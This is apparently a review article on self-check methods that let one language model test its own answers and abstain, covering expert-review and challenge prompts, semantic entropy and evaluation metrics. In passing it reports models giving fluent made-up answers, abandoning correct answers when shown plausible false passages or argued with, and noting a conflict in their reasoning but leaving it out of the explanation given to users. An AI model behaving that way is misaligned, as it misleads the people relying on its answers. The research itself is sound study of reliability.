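# Expert Review and Challenge Prompts for Detecting Unreliable Answers from One Language Model

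## What a self-check does and how its success is measured

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People ask these models about subjects such as medicine, law and history, and some of the answers are wrong. A self-check tests an answer using the same model that produced it. The model may review the answer in the role of several experts, read a passage that argues for a different answer, or answer related questions whose answers should be consistent with each other. If the answer fails the check, the system can withhold it from the user. The main appeal of a self-check is that it needs no second model and no person who already knows the answer. However, a model that got the question wrong may also get the check wrong.

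### Why wrong answers come out fluent

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model learns spelling and grammar almost perfectly because they follow patterns that recur throughout its training text. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model that has rarely seen a person's date of birth can't work it out from anything else. It has still learned what a date looks like, so it produces a well-formed one. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on these errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should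 get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound applies to models that reproduce the statistics of their training text. It doesn't apply to a system that says "I don't know" whenever a question falls outside what it has stored.

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" more often, but they argue that developers tune models to score well on tests that discourage it. Nine of the ten popular tests they looked at gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could only help a model's score.

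The three different dates come from sampling. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at temperature zero the software should always take the most likely token, while at higher temperatures the choice is partly random. Repeated draws agree when nearly all the probability is on one date and vary when it is spread across many. Most self-checks try to use that variation.

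In practice, even temperature zero does not guarantee identical output. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt about Richard Feynman at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers. This can slightly change the results, which occasionally changes which token is chosen. All 1,000 texts matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so a difference in wording does not necessarily indicate uncertainty about the fact.

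Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a model that names the target of the drug sotorasib correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others, with identical instructions. They call these arbitrary wrong answers confabulations and distinguish them from errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training text contained a common misconception. Resampling can expose confabulations but not consistent errors, because the model repeats those just as it would repeat a correct answer it knew.

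To abstain is to withhold an answer from the user. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention, distinguishes three reasons to do so: nobody could answer the question as posed, the model is likely to be wrong, or an answer would conflict with human values such as safety. The self-checks described here concern the second. The survey also counts hedged replies as partial abstention, but most of the experiments treat abstention as a yes-or-no decision.

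### Correcting an answer, rating it, and deciding whether to give it

A self-check can aim to replace a wrong answer with a better one, estimate how reliable an answer is, or decide whether the user gets the answer. These aims are easy to confuse, and success at one doesn't imply success at the others.

*Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) shows that a self-check can detect errors well without improving accuracy. Correction changes accuracy by the share of questions on which it corrects a wrong answer, minus the share on which it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Even a check that flags every error and no right answers would leave accuracy unchanged if each replacement were also wrong. Sethi ran a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 30 household tasks in a text simulation. The check reworded the prompt three times at each step and measured how often the model repeated its proposed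 action. This agreement score separated successful runs from failed ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC (a ranking measure, explained below) of 0.990. Yet the model completed the same 11 tasks with and without the check, which more than quadrupled the number of model calls. Thirty tasks are too few to estimate how often a check detects failures without improving results.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models of the time struggled to fix their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after trying. This is evidence about correction, and it doesn't settle whether the same models could have spotted which answers to hold back.

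Withholding changes which answers reach the user but never adds a correct one. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out rules for weighing the harm of an error against the harm of declining to decide. Withholding reduces coverage, the share of questions that the system answers. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) therefore requires a reliability score to improve the tradeoff between errors and coverage, not just correlate with correctness.

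### The simplest check: sample and count

Self-consistency began as a method of correction. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning many times and took the most common final answer. They expected correct reasoning to converge on one answer more than faulty reasoning does. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. The model is long obsolete, but the procedure is still the baseline for judging more elaborate checks.

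Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, turned the vote into a rule for withholding:

1. Ask the model the same question k times.
2. Put matching answers together and count the largest group.
3. Divide that count by k, and abstain if the share falls below a threshold.

Suppose ten samples give the year 1912 six times, 1913 three times and 1921 once. The largest share is 0.6. A system with a threshold of 0.5 answers 1912, and one with a threshold of 0.7 abstains.

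The choice of threshold matters a lot. Feng and colleagues set it using a separate set of questions with known answers. For a related method, which thresholds the probability the model gives to its answer, they specify the cutoff that minimizes the number of correct answers withheld plus the number of wrong answers given. This treats the two mistakes as equally bad, which they often aren't. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) starts instead from the error rate that the operator is willing to accept among the answers given. The method estimates that rate on the separate questions for each possible threshold, adds a margin for chance variation in the sample, and takes the most permissive threshold that still meets the target. How well either threshold works depends on how closely the separate questions resemble the ones users later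 ask.

The share of samples that agree on an answer can be a very poor estimate of the probability that the answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, audited 265,000 samples from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 family of models, with 50 samples per question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options each, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The model dates from April 2025, and the figure probably differs for the strongest models of late 2026. But for any model, there is no reason to assume that a share of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right unless someone has checked.

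### Semantic entropy and AUROC

Counting matching answers works well for numbers and multiple-choice letters but not for sentences, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a method for handling this, which Farquhar and colleagues later developed and tested more widely. The method samples several answers and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong in the same group if a language model judges that each implies the other in the context of the question. The method then computes the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of spread. The entropy is the sum over all groups of −p ln p, where p is the share of answers in a group.

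Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0. An even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and the 6–3–1 split above gives 0.90. If the four minority samples had named four different years, the entropy would have been 1.23, although the largest share would still be 0.6. Unlike self-consistency, semantic entropy therefore depends on how the minority answers are spread.

The full version weights each group by the probabilities the model assigned to the texts in it. The counting version used here needs only the texts, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well. The grouping can go wrong, as in one of their examples, where it separated "1 October 1998" from "1998" and so marked a correct answer as doubtful.

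Researchers mostly compare scores like these using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, with a tie counting as half. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Suppose two wrong answers have entropies of 0.69 and 1.23, and three correct ones have 0, 0 and 0.69. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs and ties in one, so the AUROC is 5.5/6, or about 0.92.

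Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of task and model, using models from 2023, and report an average of 0.790 for semantic entropy, against 0.691 for an entropy computed on the wording alone. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports between 0.724 and 0.842 for semantic entropy on five question sets with Gemma-7B, a small open model. Even on the best of the five, semantic entropy put about one pair in six in the wrong order.

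AUROC measures only ranking. It involves no threshold, so an operator can't use it to predict how many errors will get through or how many good answers will be lost.

### The four outcomes

Once a system has a threshold, every question ends in one of four ways.

| | Proposed answer correct | Proposed answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answered** | A | C |
| **Withheld** | B | D |

The proposed answer is the model's first answer, the one being tested. In an experiment, researchers keep this answer even when the system withholds it, and check it against the known solution. This lets them tell B from D, which an operator with live users cannot do.

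Feng and colleagues use four measures, where N is the total number of questions. The table below includes coverage because the other measures are hard to interpret without it. The last column shows the calculations for a system with A = 50, B = 10, C = 15 and D = 25.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | (A + C)/N | 0.65 |
| Reliable accuracy | A/(A + C) | 0.769 |
| Effective reliability | (A − C)/N | 0.35 |
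| Abstain accuracy | (A + D)/N | 0.75 |
| Abstain F1 | harmonic mean of D/(B + D) and D/(C + D) | 0.667 |

Reliable accuracy is the share of given answers that are correct. Effective reliability is the number of correct given answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of questions. Abstain accuracy is the share of all questions on which the system was right to answer or abstain. Abstain F1 combines the share of withheld answers that were wrong (25 of 35, or 0.714) with the share of wrong answers that the system withheld (25 of 40, or 0.625).

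Without any check, this model would have given 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones. The check withheld 25 of the wrong answers and 10 of the correct ones, leaving 50 correct and 15 wrong. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how bad an error is. Effective reliability subtracts one point per error, and by this measure the check raises the score from 0.20 to 0.35. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points per error, where an answer is worth giving only if its chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so the system in the example scores 50 − 135 = −85, whereas answering none of the 100 questions would score 0.

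Each measure can give a poor system a high score. A system that answers one easy question correctly and abstains on the other 99 has a reliable accuracy of 1. A system that never abstains has an abstain accuracy equal to the model's ordinary accuracy, so a strong model with no check can score 0.9. Abstain accuracy therefore depends on the model's underlying performance, although Feng and colleagues describe it as independent.

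A table from Wen and colleagues shows how far the measures can diverge. They applied the self-consistency threshold to Mistral-7B, a small model, on a set of hard knowledge puzzles. Abstain accuracy was 0.793 and abstain F1 was 0.880, but reliable accuracy was only 0.210. These figures imply that the system answered about 15 of every 100 questions and got about 3 of those right. The abstain scores were high because the model was nearly always wrong and the system rarely answered. Wen and colleagues conclude that no single number is enough to measure performance, and they recommend reporting several kinds together, including coverage.

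### Where the expert and challenge methods came from

The most direct self-check is to ask the model whether its answer is true. Feng and colleagues doubted that this was enough, citing earlier evidence of confirmation bias, in which a model may affirm an answer it has made up. In their tests on Mistral-7B, Llama 2 and ChatGPT, methods that relied on simple prompts like this averaged an abstain accuracy of 0.475, below the 0.5 expected from a coin toss. Calibration, training and self-consistency methods did better, at 0.553 to 0.595, but the stronger ones needed held-out questions, and Feng and colleagues worried that a threshold tuned on one subject would not suit another.

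Feng and colleagues proposed two methods that need no such tuning. In COOPERATE, several reviewers write feedback on the proposed answer, and a final call to the model accepts or rejects it. COMPETE shows the model a passage supporting another answer and abstains if the model switches. They presented both methods as collaboration between different models to address doubts about whether a model can judge its own answers. But in one variant, COOPERATE-self, a single model writes all the reviews and judges its own answer, so the same doubts apply.

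## Review by several experts prompted from one model

The expert reviewers in COOPERATE-self are calls to the same model, each with an instruction to focus on one area of knowledge. Because the model has the same stored knowledge in every call, the method can only work if a new prompt brings out something the model had learned but didn't use when it first answered.

### The procedure, call by call

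Feng and colleagues publish the prompts in full. The procedure for one question is:

1. The model answers the question, which gives the proposed answer (one call).
2. The model writes a passage of background knowledge about the question, focusing on factual information. It then writes another on commonsense knowledge and another on mathematical knowledge (three calls).
3. The model reads one passage along with the question and the proposed answer, and writes feedback on whether the answer is correct. It does this once for each passage (three calls).
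4. In the judge step, the model reads the question, the proposed answer and all the feedback, and chooses "True" or "False" (one call).

The system releases the proposed answer on "True" and abstains on "False". This takes eight calls per question in total. Counted the same way, asking the model directly whether its answer is true takes two, and self-consistency with five samples takes six.

Only the knowledge passage makes a reviewer an expert, since the request for feedback is worded the same for all three reviewers and doesn't mention a domain. Each reviewer receives only its own passage, and the judge step receives the feedback but none of the passages. So if a reviewer relies on an invented fact, the judge step can't trace it to its source.

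The judge can only pick one of two options, so it can't replace the answer or ask for another review. An operator who wants a graded score can use the probability that the model assigns to "False".

The three domains never change. A question about a film gets a mathematical reviewer, and a question about contract law gets no legal one.

### Three published examples

One of Feng and colleagues' examples is an accounting question about a company called Dash, which has three utility bills. The model has to select the liability Dash should report on its balance sheet for 30 June. The options are $6,000, $7,000, $10,000 and $14,000.

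| Period covered | Bill | Date paid | Owed on 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April to 15 May | $5,000 | 1 June | $0 |
| 16 May to 15 June | $6,000 | 1 July | $6,000 |
| 16 June to 15 July | $8,000 | 1 August | $4,000 |

The correct answer is $10,000. Dash hasn't yet paid the $6,000 bill, and by 30 June it has used 15 of the 30 days that the $8,000 bill covers, so it owes half of that too.

The model proposed $7,000. Two reviewers left out the half month and said the answer was $6,000 instead. One of them also mentioned a bill for 16 July to 15 August, which isn't in the question. The third reviewer wrote only that the proposed answer was incorrect. The judge step chose "False", so the system abstained.

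Abstaining was the right decision, even though none of the feedback contained the right answer. A system that used the same feedback to correct the answer would have replaced one wrong figure with another. Abstaining has the advantage that a reviewer only has to notice that something is wrong. But the reasoning that led to $6,000 would also have counted against the correct answer, $10,000, if the model had proposed it, so the example gives less reason to trust the reviewers than it first seems to.

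In another example, the model proposed that the current in the wire connected to an LED lamp is less than the current in the lamp. One reviewer said the currents were the same, one said the question didn't give enough information, and one agreed with the proposed answer. In a simple circuit the currents are the same, so the judge was right to choose "False". The reviewer who gave the right answer wrongly added that the wire must have no resistance. Resistance in the wire would lower the current in both the wire and the lamp equally.

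The failed example comes from COOPERATE-others, in which different models write the feedback but the judge step works the same way. The question was who kills Tony at the end of *West Side Story*, and the model correctly answered Chino. One reviewer agreed. The other two said, without giving evidence, that it was Bernardo, whom Tony has already killed by then. The judge step still output "False" and gave Bernardo as the correct answer.

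The system withheld a correct answer, and a system that made corrections would have given the user a wrong one. The judge couldn't have told this case apart from the LED question by the verdicts alone, because two of the three reviewers objected in both. The reviews differed in content, and the judge step is useful only if it can assess that content.

### How the judge step uses the feedback

Feng and colleagues found that the judge followed the majority of the three reviews 84.2% of the time on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 academic and professional subjects. They also read ten cases in which the judge followed the minority, and found that in eight of them the minority review contained new information worth considering. They don't attribute these figures to COOPERATE-self specifically.

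This suggests the judge does more than count votes. It doesn't show whether the judge was right when it overruled the majority, and new information can be false. The 84.2% also presumably includes cases where all three reviewers agreed. If half the panels were unanimous and the judge always followed them, it would have followed the majority in only about 68% of the split panels.

Feng and colleagues also tested how much the wording of the prompts matters by trying three rewordings of the COOPERATE-self prompts with Mistral-7B on MMLU.

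| Prompt | Reliable accuracy | Abstain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.571 | 0.564 |
| Rewording 1 | 0.540 | 0.544 |
| Rewording 2 | 0.564 | 0.498 |
| Rewording 3 | 0.562 | 0.504 |

The paper describes the method as relatively robust to small changes in wording, and the differences are modest. However, the original prompt beat all three rewordings on both measures, and two of the rewordings lowered abstain accuracy to about 0.5, the level of random guessing. The original prompt scored only six points above that level, so a six-point drop matters. A stronger model may be less sensitive to wording.

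### Where the review can break down

The knowledge passage is a weak point, since the model writes it from memory. The feedback prompt labels it "Knowledge" with no warning that it might be wrong, although the COMPETE prompt does say that the model may ignore wrong or irrelevant information. If the model has learned a false fact, it may put that fact in the passage and then use the passage to approve an answer based on the same mistake.

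Si, Shi and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence on generated passages in *Getting MoRE out of Mixture of Language Model Reasoning Experts*. They made four experts from Codex, an early OpenAI model, by prompting it in four ways. The factual expert read ten retrieved Wikipedia passages before answering. The multihop expert, for questions that take several steps, and the math expert both used worked examples with written-out reasoning. The commonsense expert first generated ten facts related to the question, much like COOPERATE-self.

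The commonsense expert outscored an ordinary prompt by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on all three commonsense question sets. On TriviaQA, it scored 64.0%, compared with 70.3% for the ordinary prompt. Generated facts may therefore help when a question needs everyday knowledge and hurt when it depends on one specific fact. The ordinary prompt also used worked examples from the same question set it was tested on, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generated facts.

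An expert prompt can also do much worse than the ordinary prompt on questions outside its domain. The math expert raised accuracy on a set of grade-school arithmetic problems from 19.5% to 61.8%, but on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it scored 21.0%, while the ordinary prompt scored 37.8%. The factual expert scored 33.1% on a set of science questions where the ordinary prompt scored 67.4%. Some of that gap may be due to formatting, since the scoring required an exact match. COOPERATE-self gives its reviewers no explicit way to say that a question falls outside their domain, so an irrelevant reviewer still writes one of the three reviews that reach the judge.

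Reviewers could also copy each other. The published version of COOPERATE-self prevents this by basing each piece of feedback only on one passage, the question and the proposed answer. Running the whole procedure in a single conversation would remove this protection, because earlier reviews would stay in the model's context. Even with separate calls, the reviewers aren't fully independent, because they all read the same proposed answer and come from the same model.

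Finally, the judge may count opinions without weighing the reasons for them. When other models reviewed the Dash answer, one called the proposed $7,000 incorrect and then said that Dash should report $7,000. A judge that reads only the first sentence would count this review as an objection, even though its conclusion supports the proposed answer.

Si and colleagues' results show that choosing the most common answer can discard many correct ones. Averaged over 12 question sets, at least one of their four experts had the right answer 69.9% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 43.6% of the time. That was worse than the best single expert (49.6%) and slightly worse than the ordinary prompt (44.3%). One question was which of two documentaries was filmed first. Three experts chose the wrong film, and only the multihop expert, the one suited to the question, chose the right one.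 The automatic system abstained, but a person who saw all four predictions trusted the wrong answer because three experts agreed on it.

### Designs that improve answers and designs that abstain

Several other methods prompt one model to act as multiple experts, but most are designed to improve the answer and never abstain. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about abstention.

*Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) introduced Solo Performance Prompting, in which a model writes the whole discussion in a single transcript. The model lists participants suited to the task, and they offer suggestions. A lead participant called "AI Assistant" then drafts an answer, collects criticism and revises the draft until all the participants are satisfied. For a task that involved the singer Jay Chou, the model created a "Jay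 Chou Fan", who supplied the name of a song and later checked that the draft included it.

Prompting GPT-4 this way raised the share of correct trivia answers it worked into a story from 77.0% to 84.7% when each story needed ten answers, and raised its accuracy on logic puzzles from 57.7% to 68.3%. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 showed no such benefit, and Llama 2 sometimes stopped after listing the participants, as if a user were supposed to reply next. These models are all obsolete now, but the result shows that a complicated prompt can fail because the model doesn't follow the procedure.

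The final agreement in Solo Performance Prompting would be a poor signal for deciding when to abstain. The discussion continues until the participants agree, so their agreement partly results from the stopping rule. Participants also see everything written before their turn, which makes copying easy.

Do, Duong and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-expert Prompting Improves Reliability, Safety and Usefulness of Large Language Models*, keep the experts apart until they have all answered. The model invents three experts for the question, each with a one-sentence description, and answers separately as each of them. A final call then works through seven steps:

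1. List the points that more than half of the experts agree on.
2. List the points on which they conflict.
3. Resolve those conflicts.
4. List the points that only one expert made.
5. Collect the points to keep.
6. Write a combined answer.
7. Choose the best answer from the combined one and the three originals.

With GPT-3.5, the method scored 89.35% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. The score was 82.37% when a simple instruction to combine the responses replaced the first six steps, so the way a model merges opinions matters a good deal. In an example about a superstition, two experts answered that it brought bad luck, while an "animal behaviorist" said it had no real effect. The combined answer kept the minority point and was correct.

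The judge step in COOPERATE-self has no comparable structure. The model reads the feedback and gives a verdict. Having it list the conflicts and the points raised by only one reviewer might help it weigh reasons. But Do and colleagues measured the truthfulness of answers, so their result doesn't show that this would improve decisions to abstain.

Si and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,200 questions with known answers to score each expert's answer, using features such as the type of expert, the model's confidence and how much the experts agreed. Their system gives the highest-scoring answer, or abstains if that score is too low. At a threshold that kept accuracy at 80%, it could answer 45.9% of questions, compared with only 26.6% without the agreement features. This is direct evidence that agreement between prompted experts can help decide when to abstain. But these experts differed more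 than COOPERATE-self's reviewers do, since one had retrieved text and the others had different worked examples. The system also needed labeled questions, which COOPERATE-self does not.

| Design | Choice of experts | What each expert does | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| COOPERATE-self (Feng and colleagues) | Same three domains every time | Reviews a proposed answer | Abstain |
| Solo Performance Prompting (Wang and colleagues) | Chosen for each task | Suggests ideas and criticizes drafts | Improve the answer |
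| Multi-expert Prompting (Do and colleagues) | Chosen for each question | Answers separately | Improve the answer |
| Mixture of reasoning experts (Si and colleagues) | Same four experts every time | Answers separately | Improve the answer and abstain |

### Choosing experts for each question

The fixed domains are probably the easiest part of COOPERATE-self to change. Wang and colleagues compared their method, which chooses participants for each task, with a version that always used an "AI Assistant" and an "Expert". Their method did better on every task they tried, partly because the fixed version sometimes stopped before answering. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much better-matched expertise helped.

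The model can also choose experts who are less helpful. In a study by Do and colleagues, people inspected the trios of experts that GPT-3.5 generated and found one expert less helpful in 27% of cases and two less helpful in another 11%. Adding experts didn't solve this, as TruthfulQA scores peaked with three experts and fell to 85.92% with five and 84.82% with ten.

In *Answering the Wrong Question*, Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) reran COOPERATE with the original three fixed domains and a single model in all the roles. They tested four newer models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on nine question sets. Some sets included questions that nobody could answer as posed, such as math problems with missing information. Average abstain accuracy ranged from 0.506 to 0.611 across the models. These results show how the original method performs on newer models, but not whether better-chosen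 experts would help.

In *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) choose viewpoints for each question so that the model can abstain. One of their examples is "Who is the bell ringer of Notre Dame?" GPT-4.5, Gemini Pro 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 all answered Quasimodo, the character in Victor Hugo's novel. The question could be about the novel or the actual cathedral, and the reference answer in the test set is "I have no comment". Asking about the history of the cathedral can lead a model to mention real people instead.

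In Aspect-Based Causal Abstention, Nguyen and colleagues first prompt the model to play two roles. One proposes ways to divide up the question, for instance by discipline or historical period, and the other rejects unsuitable ones. Together they settle on a list of viewpoints, called aspects, and give each one a weight. The model then writes several lines of reasoning from each viewpoint and samples answers based on them. A viewpoint's significance, α, is its weight multiplied by a statistical estimate of how strongly the model supports the answers from that viewpoint.

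To measure disagreement, the method turns a representative answer from each viewpoint into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning. It averages these vectors, weighted by significance α, to find a central direction, then measures the angle θ between each vector and that direction. The disagreement score is the weighted average of the angles, Σαθ/Σα.

Suppose two viewpoints give answers whose vectors are at right angles. If the viewpoints are equally significant, each answer is 45 degrees from the center and the score is 45 degrees. If one is three times as significant as the other, the center moves toward its answer and the score falls to about 32 degrees. A weakly supported objection therefore counts for less than a strongly supported one, unlike in a simple vote.

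The system abstains if the score is above a set limit, which means the viewpoints conflict. It also abstains if the central direction is close to the vector for phrases such as "I don't know", which suggests that the model lacks the knowledge. Otherwise it writes a combined answer and mentions significant dissenting views as caveats.

This method addresses two weaknesses of COOPERATE-self, because the viewpoints suit the question and the final decision considers how well supported each one is. The model also answers from each viewpoint without being influenced by a proposed answer. But the same model proposes, filters and weights the viewpoints, so if it never proposes the historical reading of the Notre Dame question, that reading can't cause a conflict. Nguyen and colleagues describe the method as abstaining before generation, but it samples several answers from every viewpoint before deciding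 whether to abstain, so it can easily need more than COOPERATE-self's eight calls.

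## Testing an answer against a case for another answer

COMPETE tests the proposed answer without any reviews, by asking the question again after the model has read a passage about a different answer.

### How COMPETE works

Feng and colleagues set out the procedure as follows:

1. The model answers the question, which gives the proposed answer.
2. The system finds an alternative. On a multiple-choice question, it picks at random one of the options that the model didn't choose. On an open question, a model suggests another answer.
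3. A model writes a "knowledge paragraph" about the alternative.
4. The original model reads that paragraph and answers the question again. The prompt tells it that it may ignore irrelevant or wrong information.
5. The system compares the two answers and records a switch if they differ.

By default, steps 2 to 5 run for three alternatives, and the system abstains if at least two of them cause a switch. This takes seven calls on a multiple-choice question and ten on an open one, so it uses about as much compute as COOPERATE-self.

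Any change of answer counts as a switch, even one to an option that the passage didn't support. The prompt in step 4 includes the passage but not the proposed answer, so the model has to reach that answer again to avoid a switch.

The method can also produce a graded score. For each alternative, Feng and colleagues take the probability of the new answer if the model switched, or 1 minus the probability of the original answer if it didn't, and average the results. If the model switches once, to an answer with a probability of 0.8, and keeps its original answer twice, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the score is (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.3)/3 = 0.4.

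In the 2024 paper, other models propose the alternatives and write the passages. Gourabathina and colleagues used a single model for every role, and average abstain accuracy on their four newer models ranged from 0.515 to 0.648. The two versions test different things because another model's passage may contain a fact that the first model lacks, in which case switching is a sensible response to new information. When one model writes its own passages, they add no new knowledge, so a switch shows only that the model's answer depends on which text it was just given.

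### Four published examples

In one question, Feng and colleagues asked whether a driver at a flashing red traffic light should stop, speed up, proceed with caution or honk the horn. The passage for honking included the claim that it was "an important traffic rule", but also the statement that drivers generally honk to warn others of danger, which weakened the case. The model kept its correct answer, "stop".

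On the question about Dash's utility bills, the model's proposed answer was a liability of $7,000. The passage supported $6,000 with the claim that the bill for 16 May to 15 June came to that amount and counted as a current liability. The model switched to $6,000. This points towards abstaining, which is the right decision because both figures are wrong. The passage left out the same half month as two of the COOPERATE-self reviewers, but it was far more plausible than the challenge about honking.

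The other two examples are less encouraging. One asks how long a day lasts on the Moon, from sunrise to sunrise. The model was given a passage supporting the answer "about 18 years" and answered 24 hours, which Feng and colleagues count as holding firm, although the correct option was 29 Earth days. An absurd alternative can't change even a wrong answer, and some alternatives will be absurd because the system picks them at random. A passage supporting the 29-day option might have worked better.

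The question in the last example is why people call Hans Kelsen's theory of law "pure". The passage was supposed to be about the option that he discussed law only in terms of justice, but partway through it described him as separating law from religion, ethics, sociology and history, which is almost word for word the correct option. The model still chose the justice option, although the details in the passage supported the correct one.

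### Whether firm knowledge resists a false passage

The reasoning behind COMPETE is that a model that has learned a fact well puts nearly all of its probability on one answer, so a single false passage shouldn't change its answer. If the model is only guessing, several answers have similar probabilities, and a passage can easily change which one it gives. A changed answer would therefore show that the model's original answer was a guess.

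This test works only if the model changes wrong answers much more often than right ones. It fails if the model follows almost any passage arguing for another answer, because the model will then change right answers too, or if the model ignores every such passage, because it will then keep its wrong answers. Research on knowledge conflicts, in which a prompt contradicts what a model has learned, suggests that either problem could occur.

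Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, first asked eight models questions without supporting text and had each model write the background to its answer. ChatGPT then wrote passages supporting a different answer. The researchers removed questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background text, so the remaining answers were fairly stable.

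When the models saw only passages supporting another answer, most of them abandoned their original answer almost every time. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, GPT-4 kept its original answer in 8.9% of cases and ChatGPT in 3.7%. The ChatGPT test is close to one-model COMPETE because ChatGPT had written the passages that misled it.

Many of the abandoned answers must have been correct. GPT-4 had originally answered about half of the PopQA questions correctly. If the share was similar in the filtered set, GPT-4 gave up more than four-fifths of its correct answers, even assuming every answer it kept was right.

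These experiments were harsher than COMPETE in that Xie and colleagues instructed the models to answer from the evidence provided, whereas the COMPETE prompt allows them to ignore it. A model that follows a false passage after being told to use it is doing what the user asked, so its answer is weak evidence of what it learned in training.

An irrelevant passage can have the same effect. When Xie and colleagues showed Llama2-7B a single passage unrelated to the question, it gave its original answer only 6.3% of the time and an irrelevant answer 92.4% of the time. ChatGPT mostly answered that it was uncertain. These passages made no case for any other answer, so persuasion can't explain the changes. COMPETE has no control for this. Repeating step 4 with an unrelated passage would show how often an answer changes merely because the prompt contains extra text.

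Models keep their original answer more often when they are given a passage supporting each answer than when they are given only the opposing case. With both passages, GPT-4 kept its answer 65.4% of the time on PopQA, and about 80% of the time on questions about the most popular subjects. This is the study's best support for the idea behind COMPETE, because a model was probably trained on more text about popular subjects and so should have learned more about them. But COMPETE presents only the opposing case. Presenting both would create another problem, because the order of the passages affects which answer the model gives. Llama2-7B kept its answer 33.3% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 82.8% of the time when that passage came second.

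Models are also more likely to accept an answer from a well-written passage. If a researcher replaces "Washington D.C." with "London" in a sentence about the capital of the United States and the Washington Monument, models tend to stick with Washington. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) uses this to explain why earlier studies disagreed. In one study, which swapped names in existing text, models kept their own answer 47% of the time, while models given Xie and colleagues' fluent passages adopted the passage's answer 96% of the time. A model could therefore switch answers more often in COMPETE because it writes better passages, even if it knows no less.

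### Current models under conflicting information

The models that Xie and colleagues tested are obsolete, but plausible text still misleads newer ones. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it had to answer from its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained highly plausible conflicting information.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) compared GPT, Claude, Gemini and open models. On all but one of the question sets, the models adopted the answer in the prompt more often than they kept their own. GPT and Claude kept their own answers most often, while Gemini behaved more like the open models. A rule that abstains after two switches out of three would therefore withhold more answers from some models than from others. This difference would partly reflect how the models respond to text in a prompt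 rather than their knowledge.

The same study recorded whether the models pointed out the conflict. Those that did were much more likely to keep their own answer. Psychology questions misled the models most often and produced the fewest warnings, so a plausible falsehood tends to change the answer without being flagged. Gemini and the open models often noted a conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation they gave the user. COMPETE uses only the final answer, so it would miss a conflict noted only in the reasoning. A system with access to the reasoning could use a noted conflict as a second signal, although Claude mentioned conflicts more in its explanations than in its reasoning.

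### Giving way in an argument

A challenge can also be a debate instead of a passage in a prompt. Wang, Yue and Sun (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, selected problems that ChatGPT had solved correctly and had it debate a second copy, which played a user with a wrong solution. They ran two debates per problem, one opened by each side, and counted a failure if the two copies agreed on a wrong answer in either debate.

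ChatGPT failed on 41.6% of the grade-school arithmetic problems. Its failure rate on other tasks ranged from 22.8% to 95.9%. GPT-4 did better but still failed on a considerable share of the problems.

Wang and colleagues then checked whether ChatGPT gave way mainly when it was unsure. They sampled nine more solutions to each problem and looked at the problems where all nine were correct. The failure rate on these arithmetic problems was still 35.1%. On CommonsenseQA 2.0, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, it was 47.0%, slightly higher than the overall rate of 46.5%. So whether ChatGPT gave way depended little on its confidence as measured by self-consistency.

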